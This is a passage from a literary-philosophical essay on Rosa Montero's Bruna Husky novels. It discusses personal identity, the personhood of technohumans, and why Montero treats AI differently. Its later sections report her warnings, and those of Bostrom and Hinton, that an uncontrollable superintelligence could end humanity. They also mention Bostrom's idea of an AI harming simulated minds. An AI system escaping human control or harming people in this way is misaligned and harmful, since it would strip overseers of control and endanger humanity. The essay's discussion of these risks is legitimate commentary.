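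According to Cosculluela, the transfer included Bruna's memories and her "rational, emotional and sensory" information. The new body has a formidable intelligence and a photographic memory, but Bruna lost her great height, her strength and the reflexes that let her react to an attack in half a second. She is disappointed with the new body and thinks she used to be a panther and is now a squirrel.

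In her Turia review, Cosculluela says that Bruna's friend Yiannis devised the experimental treatment. Cuadra credits a corporation, and sees the new body as its reward to Bruna for having served the powerful. Both may have been involved, since Yiannis, an elderly archivist, could hardly have made the body himself. But the treatment looks less like a reward if a friend thought of it.

Bruna had lived almost seven years in the combat body, and Cosculluela says that the change of body sets the counter back to zero. The new body will last about ten years, and Bruna still knows when she will die and still finds it hard to accept. Cuadra, writing three years before the fourth novel came out, calls her new means of survival virtually eternal, assuming that one body can follow another indefinitely, though Bruna has received only one new body.

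On the memory view, Bruna has survived, like Locke's prince. On the body view, she died, and a calculation rep now believes she is Bruna, much as Caín believed she was a human mother. The comparison is uncomfortable because in both cases someone puts memories from elsewhere into a technohuman's head. If Nopal's memories did not turn Bruna into Nopal, why should Bruna's memories turn this new technohuman into Bruna?

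One answer is that Nopal passed on only a childhood, while the new body received all of Bruna's experiences and feelings. Another is that Nopal was still alive as himself, whereas nobody else is left to be Bruna. This second answer has a problem. If doctors had saved the old body too, two women would have Bruna's memories, and they could not both be her. It would be strange if the woman in the new body stopped being Bruna just because the woman in the old one recovered. The English philosopher Bernard Williams raised this kind of objection to memory theories in the 1950s.

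The first answer, the memory view, is better, and it fits Bruna's statement that she is her actions and her days. Those days really happened, and the woman in the new body remembers them and carries on from them, with the same partner and profession. But the body view accounts for something the memory view misses. Bruna's quickness in a fight was part of who she was, and remembering it does not bring it back. The views also differ over the bionic arm she promised to leave to her friend Mirari, who should have inherited it when the combat body died if the body view is right, but has to wait if Bruna is still alive.

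Bruna does not settle the question herself. Cosculluela reports that in the fourth novel Bruna keeps asking who she is, whether she is real or a mirage, how many Brunas live inside her, and whether her real life was the old one or this one. Cosculluela reads the new body as a metaphor for ageing, in which people gain wisdom and serenity but lose strength and speed, and are aware of their physical decline but cannot stop it. The metaphor fits the losses better than the gains, because Bruna's new body gives her a photographic memory and another ten years of life, which old age does not usually bring.

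Montero's comments are more about mood than theories of identity. She told Martín Rodrigo that the fourth novel is in many ways the most "twilight, political and dark" of the series, and that writing it had comforted her tremendously. In her interview with Garcia Higueras (2025), she connected identity with young people who lack a sense of belonging. Years earlier, in a remark that Martín quotes, she had called the first book an existential thriller. She seems more interested in what it is like to lose a familiar body than in whether a person could survive a transfer.

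### Is she a person at all?

If the body view is right and Bruna died of the poison, the woman in the small body is wrong about who she is. But she still thinks, suffers and dreads her death, so whether she is a person doesn't depend on whether she is Bruna. Caín shows this too, because she is completely mistaken about her identity but clearly in agony.

The novels offer much evidence that technohumans are persons, beginning with their feelings. A fried seaweed sandwich reminds Bruna of Merlín's face, deformed by illness, and she has to push the image out of her mind. After Lizard brings her home from Onkalo, she pretends to be sicker than she is so that he will keep being kind to her. Clara died for someone else even though, unlike Bruna, she did not have Nopal's memories. This counts against the objection that Bruna feels like a human only because she has a human's childhood. Other technohumans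 form lasting couples and adopt children, usually sick ones, because their short lives disqualify them from a normal adoption.

One could also object that a memory writer planted the feelings. Bruna's love for Gummy is the clearest example, since the child never existed and the conspirators wanted her to love him. But her distress was real. A feeling based on a false belief can still hurt, as when a human grieves over a mistaken report of a death.

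Fear of death is the trait Montero stresses most, and the publisher's text for *Los tiempos del odio* calls death Bruna's greatest fear. This fear is good evidence that her life matters to her, but it cannot be a requirement for personhood. Nopal hates being alive, and likes androids partly because he envies their desperation to go on living, yet nobody in the novels thinks this makes him less of a person.

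Two critics find Bruna unconvincing. One of them, David Hebblethwaite, finds her flat, and his Strange Horizons review also calls the treatment of memory superficial, apart from a few disorienting scenes late in the first novel in which Bruna's own perceptions come into doubt. His complaint about memory is fair to some of the dialogue, which tends to state an idea and move on, but less fair to the series, since Clara and the second body came later. If Bruna is badly drawn, readers may care less about her, and Montero's case for technohumans will persuade fewer of them, but that does not make a technohuman any less of a person, since dull people are still people.

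Cuadra objects that Bruna looks like a liberated woman but behaves traditionally in love. She waits for Lizard to pursue her, and he intercepts her calls, hides transmitters in her clothes and repeatedly saves her life. Cuadra finds the same pattern in the story Bruna invents for Gabi, in which every dwarf rides on the shoulders of a giant. They live happily without memory until one dwarf starts recording the good moments, after which the present seems worse and death arrives. Cuadra reads the dwarf as a woman who depends on a strong man and manages him by being cleverer. But Konstantinova's retelling is hard to read as a lesson in submission, because the dwarf tricks death and brings the giant back after death carries him off.

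Cuadra's criticism of Lizard's surveillance of Bruna is more convincing, since it would be alarming in any relationship. Even so, a woman who gives up too much for a man is still a person, and her subservience is worth criticising only because she has a will of her own. It would be more troubling if a manufacturer had built the submission into Bruna, but Cuadra blames patriarchal ideas about love, which humans absorb too. He also treats her readiness to die for Lizard as the last stage of her surrender, but Clara did the same for Bruna without any romance between them.

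## Does Montero's sympathy for technohumans extend to artificial intelligence?

Montero's case for technohumans rests mostly on what they feel and fear. In *Animales difíciles*, the last novel, she turns to a different kind of artificial mind, and her attitude changes. The cover text describes a superintelligence, a machine intelligence far beyond human ability, as an absolute power that people may be unable to control and that could become a brutal weapon. Montero has often said that she fears AI, but she seems never to have asked in public what anyone might owe it.

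*Animales difíciles* has two epigraphs. One is the "best of times, worst of times" opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. The other, according to *Literary (Marta Marne) review of 'Animales difíciles', by Rosa Montero*, is a warning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that creating something smarter than you is "a basic evolutionary error". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public.

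His warning is awkward for this series, because technohumans are on average more intelligent than humans, and Bruna, in her second body, is more intelligent still. If it were a mistake to create anything more intelligent than humans, the supremacists who want to end the production of technohumans would have a point. Montero does not side with them, so she must see some difference other than intelligence between Bruna and a superintelligence.

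### Robots, brains in tanks and Minerva

The first chapter introduces several kinds of artificial being from the point of view of a petty thief, who breaks into a warehouse before dawn on 22 January 2111. A robot has already delivered his holographic banner to a bench in the Retiro park. More robots stand idle on the loading docks. He opens the lock with a ball of tactyl, the soft silicone that manufacturers use for *romigos*, or friendly robots, whose name seems to blend *robot* and *amigo*. The narrator figuratively describes some of the dock robots as sleeping, but nobody in the chapter wonders whether robots mind their work.

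The guard at the gate is a combat rep. The thief thinks of her as one of those monsters who take jobs from humans, and he is delighted that she has not noticed a *person* right under her nose. Readers of the earlier books will distrust his contempt because they have spent three novels with a combat rep, but they have no similar reason to reconsider the robots.

Inside the warehouse the thief finds hundreds of flops, officially called *kéfalos*. Each is a human brain floating in a tank of glowing yellowish liquid, connected by very fine wires to a quantum computer. Their owners have paid a company called Eternal to preserve them. The thief cannot see the appeal of spending eternity in a glass pot with nothing to see or smell, but he wonders what faces and lives these people once had.

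He places the tactyl on the control console, and all the tanks open at once. The liquid pours out, and some of the brains drop to the floor while others hang from their wires. He hears a piercing, barely audible shriek, which the narrator calls the brains' cry of agony. His limbs stiffen and he suffocates within a minute and a half.

The narrator stays so close to the thief's thoughts that the agony could be his interpretation of a noise. Any sound presumably comes from the machinery, since a brain cannot make one itself. But the scene is much less horrible if flops cannot suffer, and Montero seems to want it to be horrible. Flops are probably the easiest of the book's unusual beings to accept as persons, because each was an ordinary human until recently.

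The AI belongs to another company, Minerva. Eva Cosculluela writes in Heraldo de Aragón that the United States of the Earth is in crisis and that Dong, a populist who wants to bring back the old national borders, has taken power in a disguised coup. Minerva dominates the world and leads it in technology and AI. Bruna and Lizard come up against the company's interests while they investigate the attack on the flops. Cosculluela considers the book's central theme to be the unstoppable, uncontrollable advance of AI, along with the need for ethical regulation and the consequences for governments, the economy and the human species.

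All of these are consequences for people. Cosculluela does not describe Minerva's AI as having feelings or interests, or any character as speaking for its rights, either there or in her longer review for Turia, and neither does the cover text. Reviewers leave things out, so Montero may still have written such a character. But Cosculluela pays close attention to identity and to what makes Bruna real, so she would probably have noticed a movement for AI comparable to the Radical Replicant Movement. In her account, the AI is a source of power for the company that owns it, and Bruna remains the artificial being whose inner life matters.

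### Who may buy survival?

The thief's banner reads *O todos o ninguno*, "all or none", the slogan of the *todistas*. This clandestine group fights for equality and against the privileges of money, and it claims responsibility for the attack. Their grievance is understandable, because the law allows only people with terminal illnesses and similar conditions to become flops, and Eternal's prices exclude nearly all of them. Whether an eligible patient can go on existing therefore depends on wealth.

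The "all" in the slogan would require somebody, perhaps the state, to pay for everyone's tank, while "none" only requires someone to destroy the tanks, as the thief does. The English philosopher Derek Parfit called this way of making people equal, in which some people lose and nobody gains, "levelling down". A *todista* could reply that the rich will never share survival until they risk losing it themselves. That prediction may be right, but it is a poor defence of killing hundreds of helpless patients.

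It is also doubtful that the attack is really about equality. The thief takes orders from someone called Máster, who wants everybody to be free to become a flop whenever they like. That would remove the legal limit but not lower the price, so Eternal would gain customers and the poor would still die. The thief thinks the slogan is idiotic because he wants to have what nobody else has.

By the *todistas*' standard, Bruna is privileged too, because she got a second body and other technohumans do not. The novel's dispute over survival therefore includes technohumans as well as rich humans. But it concerns minds that already have a human or nearly human life to lose, and no one seems to be asking to preserve a machine.

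### What Montero has said about AI

Montero gave the fullest account of her views on AI to Garcia Higueras in the elDiario.es interview of 14 January 2025. She said that AI does a lot of good, for instance in medicine, but brings three serious problems. Job losses worry her least, because she expects new jobs to appear, as they did with the Industrial Revolution. She is much more worried that AI influences people's thinking and changes their relationship with reality. Her greatest worry is a superior intelligence, which Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, thinks could end humanity. At the time, she expected such an intelligence in about fifty years.

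Montero thought a superintelligence could be dangerous without being wicked. She said nobody is building an evil Fu Manchu from the films. Humans would be to a superintelligence what ants are to us, and ants do not know what a human being is and cannot make us respect their anthills. She blamed the people racing to build it, some of whom want to own the world while others are too excited by the science to think about the results. In her view, humans are emotionally children handling bombs. Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb, so she may have taken that image from him as well.

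In this interview, Montero said that nobody can control a superintelligence, but also that it would belong to somebody, perhaps Elon Musk, and carry its owner's prejudices. These worries are hard to reconcile. The cover text has the same problem, since an uncontrollable weapon would be unreliable. Perhaps she imagines that an owner would control it at first and lose control later. If so, the danger would begin as the familiar one of a few people having too much power, and only later become a new one.

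Montero repeated the warning through the summer. At the Semana Negra, a festival in Gijón, she said that AI could wipe out humanity, the Catalan newspaper Ara reported on 13 July 2025. On 6 August the news site Infobae reported her warning that people could become the ants of artificial intelligence.

By the following year she thought the danger was closer. In an interview with the Uruguayan newspaper Primera Hora, published on 9 September 2026, she said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just announced that he was about to release a superintelligence, and that if he managed it, it could finish us off at any moment. Her figure of fifty years is therefore best read as her view in January 2025.

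In another Infobae interview, republished by Diario de Cultura on 24 November 2026, Montero said that *Homo sapiens* has lived on the planet for 300,000 years and has put itself at risk of extinction three times in the last eighty, through atomic bombs, global warming and AI. She attributed all three to our misuse of technology. AI looks here like another dangerous thing that people have made, rather than a being to which they might owe something.

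Montero's anger is mostly with people. She told Primera Hora that five technology companies, which she called fascist, are taking over communications, defence, health, education and transport from Western governments. Bigots in her novels call reps monsters, but she used the word for Altman, who makes machines. The Peruvian newspaper El Comercio headlined its interview of 1 November 2026 with her view that humanity has made enormous scientific progress but remains emotionally at the level of cavemen.

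On 15 November 2026, Montero told another Peruvian newspaper, La República, that AI will very soon write like Shakespeare, and probably much better than all of us. She will still want books by humans, because she is human and old, but she accepts that other people will want to read books by AI. It would be unfair to treat this reading preference as prejudice, but it does suggest that talent alone would not make her see a machine as someone like Bruna.

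Montero appears to have said nothing publicly about whether machines could be conscious or should have rights. She raised the subject of rights for the human mind with Garcia Higueras, praising the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste's campaign for a declaration that would protect people from having their thoughts and sense of reality manipulated.

### What could justify the difference?

Montero gives three reasons for treating AI differently from technohumans: a superintelligence would be far stronger than we are, it would be inhuman, and we would not understand how it works. Readers could infer three more from the novels: technohumans have living bodies, they have a human past, and they die. Montero has not offered any of these herself.

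The body is the most natural place to look for a limit to Montero's sympathy. Sanz Alonso (2019), in *Intersecciones humanas*, recalls that Darwin's theory and later science have shown humans and other animals to be less different than people had supposed. That argument extends easily to technohumans, who grow from human stem cells, but not to software. Yet flops have lost everything except the brain, and Montero still gives them a cry of agony. Her sympathy evidently doesn't require a whole body, though it may require living tissue.

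Living tissue could matter in itself or as evidence that a being can feel. Bruna has nerves and a brain much like ours, so we have nearly the same grounds for believing in her pain as in a neighbour's. We lack those grounds with a machine that works in a completely different way. That is a good reason to be less sure that an AI feels anything, but a much weaker reason to decide that it never could.

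A human past separates technohumans from AI less clearly than it first appears. Technohumans get theirs from memory writers, and today's language models also learn from what humans have written. In a notice before the story, the publisher of *Animales difíciles* forbids anyone to train AI on the book. Learning from a novel is presumably very different from remembering a childhood as one's own. But even a technohuman with no implanted memories would feel hunger and pain, so a borrowed past can hardly be what makes a technohuman a person.

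Technohumans' mortality probably best explains Montero's sympathy for them, because she gave Bruna her own rage at death. An AI that could run indefinitely would not share her fear of death. But making mortality a condition for personhood would have strange results. Technohumans would become less entitled to their rights if TTT were cured, and a patient would stop being a person on entering one of Eternal's tanks.

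The remaining explanation is power. Ramón García quotes the critic Amell, who wrote in 1992 that Montero's fiction is full of marginal characters who suffer under the law of the strongest, where the strong crush the weak and the weak crush those weaker still. Technohumans are among the weak in most of the Bruna Husky books, and all humans would be weak beside a superintelligence. Montero's comparison with ants fits this pattern because it depends on how little thought we give to an anthill. She can side with Bruna against the companies and with humanity against a superintelligence without changing her principles.

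Yet technohumans did not lose their claim to rights by being dangerous. They gained legal equality even though their revolt began with a massacre. Morlay could negotiate because the two sides could hurt each other and could understand what the other wanted. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1751 that rules of justice apply only among beings of roughly equal strength, and that much weaker creatures must rely on the kindness of the strong. If Montero is right about the ants, humans would have nothing to bargain with. She could then be right to fear a superintelligence even if it were a person, just as someone can reasonably fear a tyrant without doubting that the tyrant has feelings.

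Power also cannot explain the indifference to weaker machines. The *romigos* and the robots on the loading dock threaten nobody, and people own them, give them orders and switch them off. This is no more troubling than owning a lift if the machines feel nothing, but any that could suffer would be in much the same position as the first technohumans. Bostrom took the possibility of machine suffering seriously, as well as the danger from AI. In *Superintelligence* he warned that a powerful AI might create conscious minds inside its simulations and then destroy them, which he called "mind crime".
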